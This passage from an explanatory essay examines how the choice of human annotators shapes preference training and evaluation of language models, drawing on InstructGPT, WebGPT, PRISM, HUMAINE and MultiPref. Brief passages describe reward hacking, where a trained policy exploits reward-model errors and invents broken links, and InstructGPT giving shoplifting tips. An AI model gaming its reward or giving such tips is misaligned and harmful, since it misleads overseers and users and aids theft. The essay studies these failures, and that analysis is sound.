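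Quality control may have made the annotators more alike. Scale tested its freelancers on questions that several trusted annotators had answered the same way, and removed the freelancers who did badly. This removes careless workers, but also careful ones who judge differently from the trusted annotators. New annotators who pass the same test will probably have many of the same habits.

### Training annotators to agree with researchers

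The following year, Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, tried to fix what they described as a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what annotators had rewarded. In the earlier study, annotators had judged a model that was changing as they worked, and the researchers often discovered bad data only after the model had trained on it. Stiennon and colleagues instead collected judgments in large batches, which gave them time to check the data.

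The team also worked much more closely with the annotators. New recruits judged a shared set of summaries and, for some of them, were immediately told which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. They could ask questions in a chat room or on video calls. The team dismissed the weakest performers and regularly repeated one kind of comparison to check whether annotators' standards were drifting.

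On summaries from one of the models, annotators then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This largely solved the team's original problem, since the team had defined a good summary by its own judgment. The agreement doesn't show that other readers would agree too, because these annotators applied the researchers' standards in both training and evaluation.

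Together, the two studies show how much preferences can depend on the annotators. In the first, annotators preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time. In the second, summaries copied from the openings of Reddit posts did poorly. The later team had also removed many poor summaries from the data, so the annotators may not be the only reason for the difference.

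On news articles, though, the second group of annotators also preferred the opening sentences, rating them 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.5 for the human-written summaries. To check whether this was a mistake, the researchers examined a sample of 143 comparisons and found 20 in which the opening had won by at least three points. In 13 of these, the human-written summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. News sites had written these summaries for people who had already seen the headline, but the annotators hadn't seen it. The researchers concluded that the annotators' ratings were generally right, so a preference that surprises researchers isn't always a mistake.

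### One group of annotators, two reward models

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested their training for a related problem. They split their comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained language models to score well on the first reward model and checked the results with the second.

At first, scores from both reward models improved by similar amounts. After about 150,000 training samples, the first model began to give higher scores than the second. From that point, some of the apparent progress came from exploiting errors that only the first model made. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. Comparing the two models' scores can show when training has gone too far, without new human judgments.

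But Bai and colleagues split the data by comparison rather than by annotator. At one stage, roughly 20 annotators had produced about 80% of the data. A random split puts comparisons from each person in both halves, so both reward models would learn to score broken links highly. If a language model invented more links, its scores from both would rise, and no gap between them would reveal the problem. The researchers acknowledged that the two reward models might fail in the same way.

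A better test for annotators' habits would keep each person's comparisons in the same half, just as OpenAI kept each customer's prompts in the same set. A larger gap between the reward models would then suggest that the first had learned habits peculiar to its own annotators. The test would still miss any habit that both groups share.

### Quality plus tilt

A simple model shows how much difference this can make. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) assumes that each annotator has a personal reward function and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, the one that turns a difference in scores into a chance of winning. To simplify further, suppose an annotator's score for an answer is the sum of its quality, on which everyone agrees, and a personal tilt, which covers tastes and shortcuts. The chance that the annotator prefers the new model's answer to the baseline's is then

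P = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + t)),

where q is the new model's lead in quality and t is the extra lead it gets from the tilt.

Suppose q is 0.4, and training has adapted the model to its annotators so well that t is 0.6. These numbers are invented.

| Who judges | Share of the tilt | q + t | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training annotators | 100% | 1.00 | 73% |
| New annotators with similar habits | 80% | 0.88 | 71% |
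| People without these habits | 0% | 0.40 | 60% |
| People who dislike what the tilt rewards | −100% | −0.20 | 45% |

The tilt adds 13 points to the win rate, but replacing the annotators with similar people removes only about two of those points, because it removes only the effect of preferences that the new annotators don't share. Many tests are too small to detect a two-point difference. A developer who saw win rates of 73% with the original annotators and 71% with the new ones might conclude that the model hadn't adapted to its annotators, even though more than half of its lead comes from the tilt.

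A developer can't work out the size of the tilt from the two win rates alone. Both groups would give the model 73% if it had no tilt and a quality lead of 1.0, or if its quality lead were 0.4 and the new annotators shared the whole tilt. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs judges who are likely to have different habits, or a direct check of quality, such as opening the links.

Individual habits are probably a minor problem in a large group. If forty annotators have unrelated habits and contribute equally, the average habit is only about a sixth as strong as a typical individual one, because the average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the group's size. The habits that remain are mostly ones the annotators share through their recruitment, instructions, working conditions or culture. New annotators hired in the same way are likely to share many of these habits, so OpenAI's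 second group of InstructGPT annotators is more informative the less it resembled the first.

Outsiders often can't estimate this resemblance. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on annotator disagreement, cites an analysis finding that major developers virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### Preferences that most people share

Some preferences are so common that an ordinary change of annotators would not expose them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured several of these preferences by having GPT-4o rewrite answers into pairs that differed mainly in one feature, such as length. For 100 pairs per feature, they compared the choices of four reward models with the majority of three votes from new human judges.

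The original annotators and the new judges both favored lists and other visible structure. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had such structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models scored the more structured version higher in about 90% of the rewritten pairs, and the new judges chose it at about the same rate. Using separate annotators would therefore not have flagged a model that turns everything into a list. This may be fine if users like lists as much as the judges did, though a preference in a single comparison doesn't show that people want lists in every answer.

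The reward models favoured length and jargon much more than people did. They scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. They scored the version with more jargon higher in about 48% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 21%. The training data favoured jargon only slightly. When only one answer contained it, annotators had chosen that answer 54% of the time. Jargon may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons. Human judges would notice too much of it, and the original annotators might well notice too, because the exaggeration comes from the reward model rather than from them.

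Developers can correct some of these errors in training. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that marked a good answer as preferred over a worse one they had filled with jargon or vague claims. Disagreement between the reward models and people then fell by about 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. It fell by only about 3 points for length, which could be due to chance.

The evidence on flattery is mixed. People chose the more flattering version in only about half of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, but earlier research reviewed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people prefer responses that agree with them. The same review cites evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. This bias would be especially hard to detect with new annotators, because a confident but false answer that convinces the first group will probably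 convince the second too, unless someone in the second group checks the facts.

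## What happened when new annotators judged the models?

The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data also did OpenAI's main evaluations, including the comparison in which they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of annotators, who had produced no training data, for a supplementary check that the researchers call preliminary.

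### OpenAI's second group

OpenAI found the held-out annotators through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, the same vendors it used for the original team. Unlike the original team, the held-out annotators didn't take a screening test.

In the test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers to customers' prompts, and the researchers measured how often the results matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. They then listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a writing grade of 6. OpenAI therefore chose its training annotators partly because they ranked answers the way its researchers did. It did not screen the held-out annotators this way, so they were a better check than a second screened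 team would have been.

Both groups compared the models with the largest SFT model, on prompts written for InstructGPT and on prompts written for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that the two groups had similar preferences, and that the held-out annotators rated every InstructGPT model far above the GPT-3 baselines, including the smallest InstructGPT model, which is less than a hundredth the size of the largest GPT-3.

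The researchers conclude that InstructGPT isn't simply overfitting to the preferences of its training annotators. This is reasonable, but GPT-3 was easy to beat. It often didn't attempt the task, as when it answered a request for a story with more story assignments, and people with very different habits would all mark it down for that. Annotators' habits matter more when two models are closer in quality, such as InstructGPT and the SFT model. The researchers plotted those results too, but their written account of the held-out group focuses on GPT-3.

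The held-out win rates also appear only as points on a graph. The 85% comes from a direct comparison between InstructGPT and GPT-3, and the paper gives no matching figure for the held-out group. So the check is better evidence for the ranking of the models than for the exact size of InstructGPT's lead.

### Why the new annotators agreed more often

Training annotators agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and held-out annotators agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it's surprising at first because the group with less preparation was more consistent.

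Perhaps the held-out annotators had easier comparisons. Most of the training comparisons were between answers from SFT models, which can be hard to tell apart. The held-out annotators worked only on the evaluation, where some comparisons were between InstructGPT and GPT-3. Suppose that annotators agree 95% of the time when one answer is obviously better and 70% of the time otherwise. Overall, they will agree 72.5% of the time if 10% of comparisons are obvious, and 77.5% if 30% are. These numbers are invented, but they show that a moderate difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap.

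The guidelines may also have affected the results. OpenAI revised them throughout the project and rewrote passages that annotators found confusing, so the training annotators' judgments probably reflect several versions. The held-out annotators started after most of these revisions.

Another possibility is that unscreened annotators relied more on obvious cues, such as length or a confident tone, and people who use the same shortcut often agree with each other. OpenAI also tried to choose training annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, and such annotators may disagree more about delicate topics because they notice more.

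Agreement within each group doesn't show whether the two groups have the same preferences. To find out, the researchers would need to know how often a training annotator and a held-out annotator make the same choice on the same comparison. A rate of 75% would mean the groups were nearly interchangeable, while 60% would mean each had its own consistent tastes. Ouyang and colleagues don't report this rate, and they couldn't have calculated it from most of their data because, to save money, they usually had only one person judge each comparison.

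### Predicting the choices of unfamiliar annotators

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had learned the habits of particular annotators. They split the training annotators into five groups, each responsible for about the same amount of comparison data. They trained a reward model on data from four groups and measured how often it predicted the fifth group's choices, then repeated this until each group had been left out once.

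The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators they had learned from and 69.6% of choices by new annotators. The paper's appendix reverses the labels, giving 72.4% as the accuracy between groups and 69.6% as the accuracy within them. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the main text describes a small decrease for unseen annotators, and there is no obvious reason why a reward model would predict their choices better than those of the annotators it learned from.

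With new annotators, the reward models' advantage over guessing (50%) fell by about an eighth, from 22.4 points to 19.6. The margins of error are 0.4 and 0.9 points, so the drop is probably real, which would mean the reward models had learned something about particular annotators. But 2.8 points is small compared with the drop of up to 23 points that Geva and colleagues found for unseen question writers.

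No reward model can predict every choice if annotators disagree and the model has no information about who is choosing. The highest possible accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. If annotators are unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest, an agreement rate of 72.6% means they are unanimous on about 45% of them, and the best possible model would match a given annotator's choice about 73% of the time. If every comparison instead divides annotators by the same margin, that margin must be about 84 to 16, and the best possible model would be right about 84% of the time. The true limit is probably between these two figures, which would put the reward models' 69.6% on new annotators between 3 and 14 points below it.

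This test's main weakness is that all five groups belonged to the same screened team. They worked from the same guidelines and could ask the researchers questions in the same chat room. In the quality-plus-tilt model, the test can detect only the part of the tilt that varies between groups. The appendix accordingly claims only that reward models generalise to new annotators from the same set.

Some of the drop may have come from differences in the prompts rather than in the annotators. OpenAI generally told annotators to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, so the five groups may have judged somewhat different prompts.

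A small drop in the reward model's accuracy can still have a large effect on the language model. The accuracy test used answers written by existing models, and reinforcement learning can magnify a slight preference. It's therefore useful that OpenAI also had held-out annotators judge the finished models.

### What both groups had in common

The held-out annotators used the same web interface as everyone else who judged answers for OpenAI, including the researchers, with the same boxes to tick for particular faults. One box was for answers that were inappropriate for a customer assistant, and others were for answers that expressed an opinion or a moral judgment. A form like this directs attention to the listed faults and away from other qualities, such as whether a story is any good. New annotators who fill in the same form will tend to notice the same things as the original annotators.

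The vendors determine who applies for the work. Ouyang and colleagues describe their training annotators as mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. The second group came from the same vendors and probably had much the same background, so the check provides little evidence of how annotators from other populations would judge the models.

OpenAI changed the top priority in its annotator guidelines from helpfulness during training to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Annotators could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one, such as medical advice or a loan application. For borderline cases, OpenAI told annotators to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

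The researchers say they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They had put helpfulness first in training because teaching a model when to refuse involved difficult design choices, which they left for later.

This change probably made the evaluation harder for InstructGPT. In an example the researchers chose to illustrate the problem, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. InstructGPT gives practical tips, while GPT-3 lists other questions. An annotator following the training guidelines should prefer the tips. The evaluation guidelines define harmlessness to include not promoting illegal activity, so an annotator following them might well choose GPT-3's useless list. But annotators marked only about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, so the change can't have lowered InstructGPT's overall score much.

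The new guidelines also make the held-out group more useful. The training annotators had already ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts with helpfulness first, and some may have kept doing so out of habit, which would have favoured InstructGPT. The held-out annotators, who had never worked under the old priorities, reached similar results, so this habit probably contributed little to InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. But any assumption about good answers that remained in the revised guidelines would have influenced both groups.

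### WebGPT's new contractors

A few months earlier, another OpenAI team had changed much more than the annotators. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web in a text-only browser and citing what it found. The questions came from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Fifty-six contractors provided the training data by answering questions with the browser themselves and comparing the model's answers. Five of them provided about half of it.

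The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that its reward model scored highest. The contractors' preferences therefore directly influenced which answers reached the evaluation. The researchers compared this version with two kinds of human answer, on forum questions that they had kept out of training.

| | Against contractors' answers | Against Reddit answers |
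|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Answers that contractors wrote using the same browser | The highest-voted answer on the forum |
| Judging | The same procedure as for training data | New contractors who didn't know the detailed instructions |
| Instructions | Detailed | Minimal |
| Citations | Visible | Removed from WebGPT's answers |
| Win rate, with ties as half | 56% | 69% |

Under the detailed procedure, annotators rated how trustworthy each source was, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then chose an answer. Each comparison took about ten minutes. In the minimal version, annotators judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would be more helpful to the person who had asked. Nakano and colleagues created this version because they worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users care about, and that citations would reveal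 which answer was WebGPT's, since people on Reddit rarely include them.

They nevertheless trusted the 56% result more. They argue that annotators find it hard to check facts without sources, even with a search engine, and that minimal instructions make it hard to know why anyone preferred an answer. Removing the citations didn't fully disguise WebGPT, because its style still differed from Reddit users'. Annotators were told not to open the links in some Reddit answers, which may have counted against those answers. People also visit the forum for original, simplified explanations, but the annotators weren't judging originality. Many questions there get only a few low-effort answers.

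These are good reasons, but most of them concern the Reddit answers and the missing sources, and they don't show that the new contractors were worse judges. The researchers changed the competing answers, the judges, the instructions and the citations at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the 13-point difference. The Reddit answers may have been easier to beat, so the difference doesn't show that the new annotators liked WebGPT more. To isolate the effect of the judges, the researchers could have had the new contractors compare WebGPT with the answers the original contractors had written.

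The 56% has a weakness that the researchers also recognise. Their procedure rewards claims with convincing sources, which encourages a model to pick sources that annotators will find convincing, even if those sources misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Annotators who apply the same procedure in the evaluation will probably find them convincing again. The contractors in the Reddit comparison at least didn't use that procedure, and they had instructions to look up any claim that wasn't obvious to them.

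Agreement rates can't rule this problem out. Two contractors agreed 73% of the time, and a contractor and a researcher agreed 74% of the time. The InstructGPT study doesn't report a cross-group figure like the second one. The similar rates suggest that the researchers and contractors applied the criteria in much the same way. But the researchers had written the criteria, manually checked applicants' work during a paid trial, and monitored agreement afterwards, so we can infer little from these rates about people who had never seen the instructions.

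InstructGPT's check was a cleaner experiment, because OpenAI changed the annotators and kept most other things the same. WebGPT's new contractors were more independent of the training process. An evaluation could have both advantages if one group judged pairs of answers using the developer's guidelines and another judged the same pairs with almost no guidelines.

### Who judges the models now?

More recent publications often describe the judges but leave their connection to the training data unclear. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere reports a human evaluation on about 800 prompts, most of which its own pool of annotators wrote from scratch. About 65 annotators contributed to a typical comparison with a competitor's model. Cohere doesn't state in the evaluation section whether any of them also supplied training data, although a company with a standing pool of annotators could easily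 use it for both.

Cohere had its annotators write new prompts so that competitors' models wouldn't have been trained on them, but this doesn't prevent leakage on Cohere's own side. If the same people wrote prompts for Command A's training, Command A would have had more training on their style of prompt than any competitor's model.

Amazon hired an outside vendor to judge its video generator, Nova Reel. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), the aim was a rigorous, consistent and unbiased evaluation. A vendor's staff probably have less reason to favour Amazon than Amazon's own employees do, but Amazon supplied detailed guidelines with examples, and the vendor kept using feedback to improve the annotators' accuracy. This improves consistency by moving annotators towards the developer's standards, which makes them less like ordinary viewers. Using a vendor also doesn't guarantee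 that the evaluators are separate from the people who produced the training data, since one vendor may supply both, as Scale AI did for OpenAI.

To check for overlap themselves, outsiders would need to know who produced the training data, which developers rarely publish. Bommasani et al. (2025), in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, found that most or all developers still disclosed little about data labour, the work of creating and labelling training data. Developers had meanwhile become more open about other things, often because the index's researchers asked them. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) repeated the assessment with new indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Companies averaged 40 points out of 100, a significant decline from the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The index covers many subjects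 besides annotation, so the overall score is only weak evidence about human evaluations.

*SIPO* (2025), which presents a training method for image generators, states explicitly that none of its 12 annotators took part in developing or training the models. Similar statements would be useful for language models. However, all 12 annotators were between 21 and 25 years old, so their separation from training doesn't make them representative.

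Other papers describe their judges but leave unclear how independent they were. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), researchers asked 100 university students who regularly used question-and-answer sites to choose between a model's answer and a real user's. The students suited the task, but the description doesn't mention whether any of them had contributed training data. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a smaller check, in which three non-experts compared a language model's answers to 150 prompts before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers hid which model was which, but they recruited the judges internally, so the judges may still have known what the project was trying to achieve. The researchers present the check only as additional evidence for their automatic results.

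*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. The paper introduces a new way to train image generators on preferences and compares it with other methods on 30 prompts, with one author as the only annotator. The author judged each comparison once, so there is no agreement rate. The new method generally won on visual quality and was competitive on how accurately the images showed the requested text.

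This evaluation technically has annotator separation, because the author who judged the images had produced none of the training preferences, which came from software that checked the text in each image. But the author had an obvious interest in the result. Hiding the methods' names would also have helped less than usual, because someone who had spent months studying the competing methods' flaws could probably recognise those methods' images. Han and colleagues at least state clearly who the annotator was, so readers can discount the result.

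Reporting standards could make such disclosure routine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, requires developers to state human graders' qualifications and the institutions they belong to. To comply fully, developers must also state how many graders there were and how they recruited them. With that information, readers could spot a test judged by a developer's own staff, but they still couldn't tell whether outside graders had also worked on the training data, which a developer could state in one sentence.

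## Do the results hold for other kinds of people?

OpenAI's held-out annotators were different people from the training annotators, but probably similar to them. People from other populations might judge InstructGPT differently. The customers who wrote the prompts might too, since the annotators had to guess what those customers wanted.

Nineteen of the roughly forty training annotators answered a voluntary survey about themselves. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Almost 90% had a university degree. These figures are rough, since one answer moves them by about five percentage points and around half of the team didn't reply. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the team doesn't represent everyone who will use the models. For legal reasons, OpenAI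 couldn't select contractors by demographic group.

Annotators marked the customer's intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts, which doesn't include misunderstandings they didn't notice. One sample prompt asks for ten science fiction books to read next. An annotator can judge whether the list is sensible, but not whether the customer has already read some of the books. The customer also isn't always the person who reads the answer. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a company might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

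### People from 75 countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Most participants had six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They judged answers to their own prompts, so they didn't have to guess what the writer meant.

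The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. These are some of the largest shifts, and chance may explain part of them. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, the top ten models were hard to tell apart.

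Model rankings also depend on the topic. Zephyr 7B did very well on controversial subjects but not on free topics, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Older participants talked more about elections and travel than younger ones, so two groups can rank models differently just because they ask about different things. But topic doesn't explain all of the differences, because Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed within clusters of nearly identical prompts. In one such cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists.

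PRISM's participants were more diverse than OpenAI's team, but they all spoke English and did paid online work. They were also disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### A reward model meets 278 new people

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, used PRISM to test how well a reward model predicts the preferences of people whose ratings it hasn't learned from. The model learned from about 21,500 pairs of answers rated by 1,113 participants. It then predicted which answer in a pair another 278 participants had rated higher, and was right 64.0% of the time.

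This figure can't be compared directly with the 69.6% that OpenAI's reward models reached on unfamiliar annotators. Many PRISM conversations were about values or controversies, where people disagree more and even a perfect reward model would make more mistakes. The models in PRISM were told to keep their answers to 50 words, which leaves fewer differences to judge. OpenAI's annotators had passed a screening test and followed guidelines, which both make choices more predictable. Because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, the reward model was tested on new prompts as well as new people.

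The drop in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar people within one study would be a more useful number. Raj also reports 68.3% accuracy for a group of 1,394 participants that includes the people used in training. The gap of about four points is suggestive, but the larger group's data probably include comparisons that the reward model was trained on.

Raj chose the 278 people from the same pool as the other 1,113, so this only tests the reward model on new individuals of the same kind, although the pool is unusually varied. To test other populations, a researcher could, for example, train the reward model without the participants from Africa and then measure its accuracy on them.

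### Older and younger users

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a much larger comparison of 28 models. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that representative samples matter. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

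Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they picked an overall winner or declared a tie, and did the same for four qualities, such as communication style. The researchers fitted an extended Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a general strength plus an adjustment for each demographic group. They weighted the groups to match census figures.

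Weighting can change a result considerably. Suppose a new model wins 70% of comparisons among people under 35 and 55% among older people. If three quarters of the annotators are under 35, as in OpenAI's survey, the overall win rate is about 66%. If only 30% of the target population is under 35, the weighted win rate is 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 55%, or about 60%. Census weights suit a product meant for everyone, but a developer who cares about current customers should weight by their ages instead.

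Preferences among HUMAINE's participants differed more by age than by ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older group. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people.

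Some movement in the ranks is inevitable, because each model appeared in only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group on average and many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But the groups were of similar size, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why the shifts by age were about twice as large as the others. Topics might explain some of the difference, because Petrova and colleagues let people talk about whatever they liked and didn't adjust for topic in their statistical model.

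This suggests that the age of InstructGPT's annotators deserves more attention than it usually gets. Only one respondent to OpenAI's survey was over 54. HUMAINE can't show how older people would have judged InstructGPT, but the model's lead over GPT-3 was large enough to persist despite a lot of disagreement.

A representative group of people can't judge qualities that their conversations don't bring out. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when judging the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to compare these qualities should set up conversations about sensitive or high-stakes subjects.

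### Experts and ordinary annotators

MultiPref is a public data set designed to compare experts with ordinary annotators. According to *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), it contains 10,461 comparisons on 5,323 prompts, judged by 227 people. Two ordinary annotators and two experts with graduate degrees in a relevant field judged each pair of answers.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two ordinary annotators agreed with each other. The two groups chose different answers on 9.2% of these.

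Chance could produce most or all of this apparent clash between experts and everyone else. Suppose there are no ties and all four annotators come from a single pool in which any two people agree 72.6% of the time, as OpenAI's training annotators did. If the four were split into pairs at random, the pairs would choose opposite winners in about 7% to 12% of the comparisons where each pair was unanimous, depending on how the disagreement is spread across comparisons. Jha could test for this by regrouping MultiPref's annotators at random and checking whether the 9.2% falls.

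When ties were allowed, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all comparisons.

Most of this disagreement doesn't come from mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's pairs, not counting cases where everyone had at most a slight preference. They then read a sample to find out why. A single disagreement could have several causes. Two of the examples below come from HelpSteer2, a similar data set.

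| Cause | Share of sampled MultiPref disagreements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | An answer of 356 words or one of 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift |
| Format | 20% | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two kinds of hot pot |
| Unclear request | 20% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other starts acting like one |
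| Safety | 16% | Whether to suggest ways to physically discipline a pet |
| Errors | 14% | A made-up or incorrect statement that some annotators miss or forgive |
| Taste | 14% | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Technical level | 10% | A simpler or more advanced explanation of Schrödinger's cat |

Expertise helps with judging errors and perhaps technical level, but it doesn't make someone a better judge of how long an answer to an everyday question should be. This may be why replacing ordinary annotators with experts had little effect on the overall results. Jha found that both groups ranked MultiPref's six models in the same order, and that individual win rates moved by less than three points. A shift of that size would leave a result like InstructGPT's 85% well above half, but it could reverse a win rate of 51%. Jha also warns that the order held partly because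 most of the six models were fairly far apart. With ten models spread over the same range, changing the annotators would have an 86% chance of changing the rank of at least one.

Expertise should matter more when the answer is professional work. An ordinary annotator can say which of two financial spreadsheets looks better, but may not notice that a formula is wrong. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared models' work with work by human experts without being told which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. This measure counts a tie as a full win, so the usual win rate, which counts a tie as half a win, would be lower.

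Presentation may influence even professionals' judgments. Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on aesthetics, such as document formatting. Hiding the models' names didn't fully disguise them, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok's responses occasionally included its name.

The models in that comparison are now out of date, and newer results with professional judges aren't always available. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses GDPval's tasks but replaces the professional judges with a model. The model's decisions matched those of human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 85%.

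### Letting users judge their own prompts

A fifth of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues sampled from MultiPref arose because the prompt had more than one valid reading. The person who wrote the prompt could settle most of these immediately. ChatGPT already collects judgments from prompt writers by occasionally asking users which of two answers is better.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, because they know what they meant and often know the subject better than a hired annotator. However, nobody pays them to be careful, and some will click on either answer just to continue. A company can test its contractors with questions that have known answers, but it can't test users this way because they choose their own questions.

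Cai and Li propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then estimating how attentive each user is from how often they choose the stronger one. In their formula, the chance that a user does so is

P = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a random clicker picks it 50% of the time. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness and how attentiveness varies across users, so the company can discard the careless users' choices.

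The method needs a fairly long history for each user, because someone who clicks at random will still choose the stronger model at least 14 times out of 20 about 6% of the time. The company also needs to know μ in advance, because a fully attentive user with a μ of 0.6 makes the same choices on average as a mostly careless user with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons judged by experts or engineers. In their main analysis, they assume that μ is the same for every user.

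That assumption could skew an evaluation. Suppose all the users are careful, but half of them prefer the new model 80% of the time and the other half prefer it 40% of the time. The true win rate is 60%. But if the company assumes the new model is stronger, the second group looks less attentive than people clicking at random, who would pick the new model half the time. Discarding that group raises the win rate to 80%. Cai and Li designed the method for cleaning training data, and they suggest grouping users when their prompts differ too much. An evaluator would do better to measure attention without looking at which model people prefer.

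HUMAINE used a language model to look for signs of low effort, such as single-word messages and repeated text. Participants received warnings, and the researchers removed those who got three, less than 1.6% of the sample. The design combines users' knowledge of their own intentions with some quality control.

The drawback of a paid study is that participants may not ask for the same things as customers with work to do. About 72% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for information, while most of InstructGPT's prompts asked for writing or ideas. The two studies used different categories, but the gap is large.

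Users are also better at judging whether an answer gave them what they wanted than whether it is true. Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, at about 13% of conversations, and people who ask medical questions usually can't tell whether the answer is right. For these questions, a good evaluation might ask users which answer met their need and ask doctors which one was accurate.

### One average or results by group?

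A developer usually releases the same model to everyone and so has to combine people's preferences. An average win rate is simple, uses all the data, and has less random error than a result for any one group. If a developer tests 22 groups separately at the usual 5% significance level, about one will appear to differ from the rest by chance.

Group labels can also be poor guides to what a particular person wants. Xu and Jurgens (2026) reviewed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement in *Beyond Consensus*. They found that traits such as gender, race and politics influence judgments of, for example, offensive language, but don't consistently explain differences on less socially charged tasks. They warn against predicting individuals' judgments from their group. In Raj's analysis of PRISM, only one of six traits, gender, was clearly linked to how people used the rating scale, and it explained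 about 2% of the variation in their baseline scores. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because adding ten points to all of a person's scores wouldn't change which answers they prefer.

An average can hide people whom the model serves badly, which is a reason to report results by group. If a new model wins 65% of comparisons against the old one among four fifths of users and 40% among the rest, its overall win rate is 60%, even though that last fifth would on average be better off with the old model.

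Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in PRISM's American data. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 people, picked the model each sample rated highest, and checked how other people had rated that model. When the samples included only white participants, the population as a whole liked the chosen models at least as much as those chosen using representative samples, but non-white participants liked them less. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three others.

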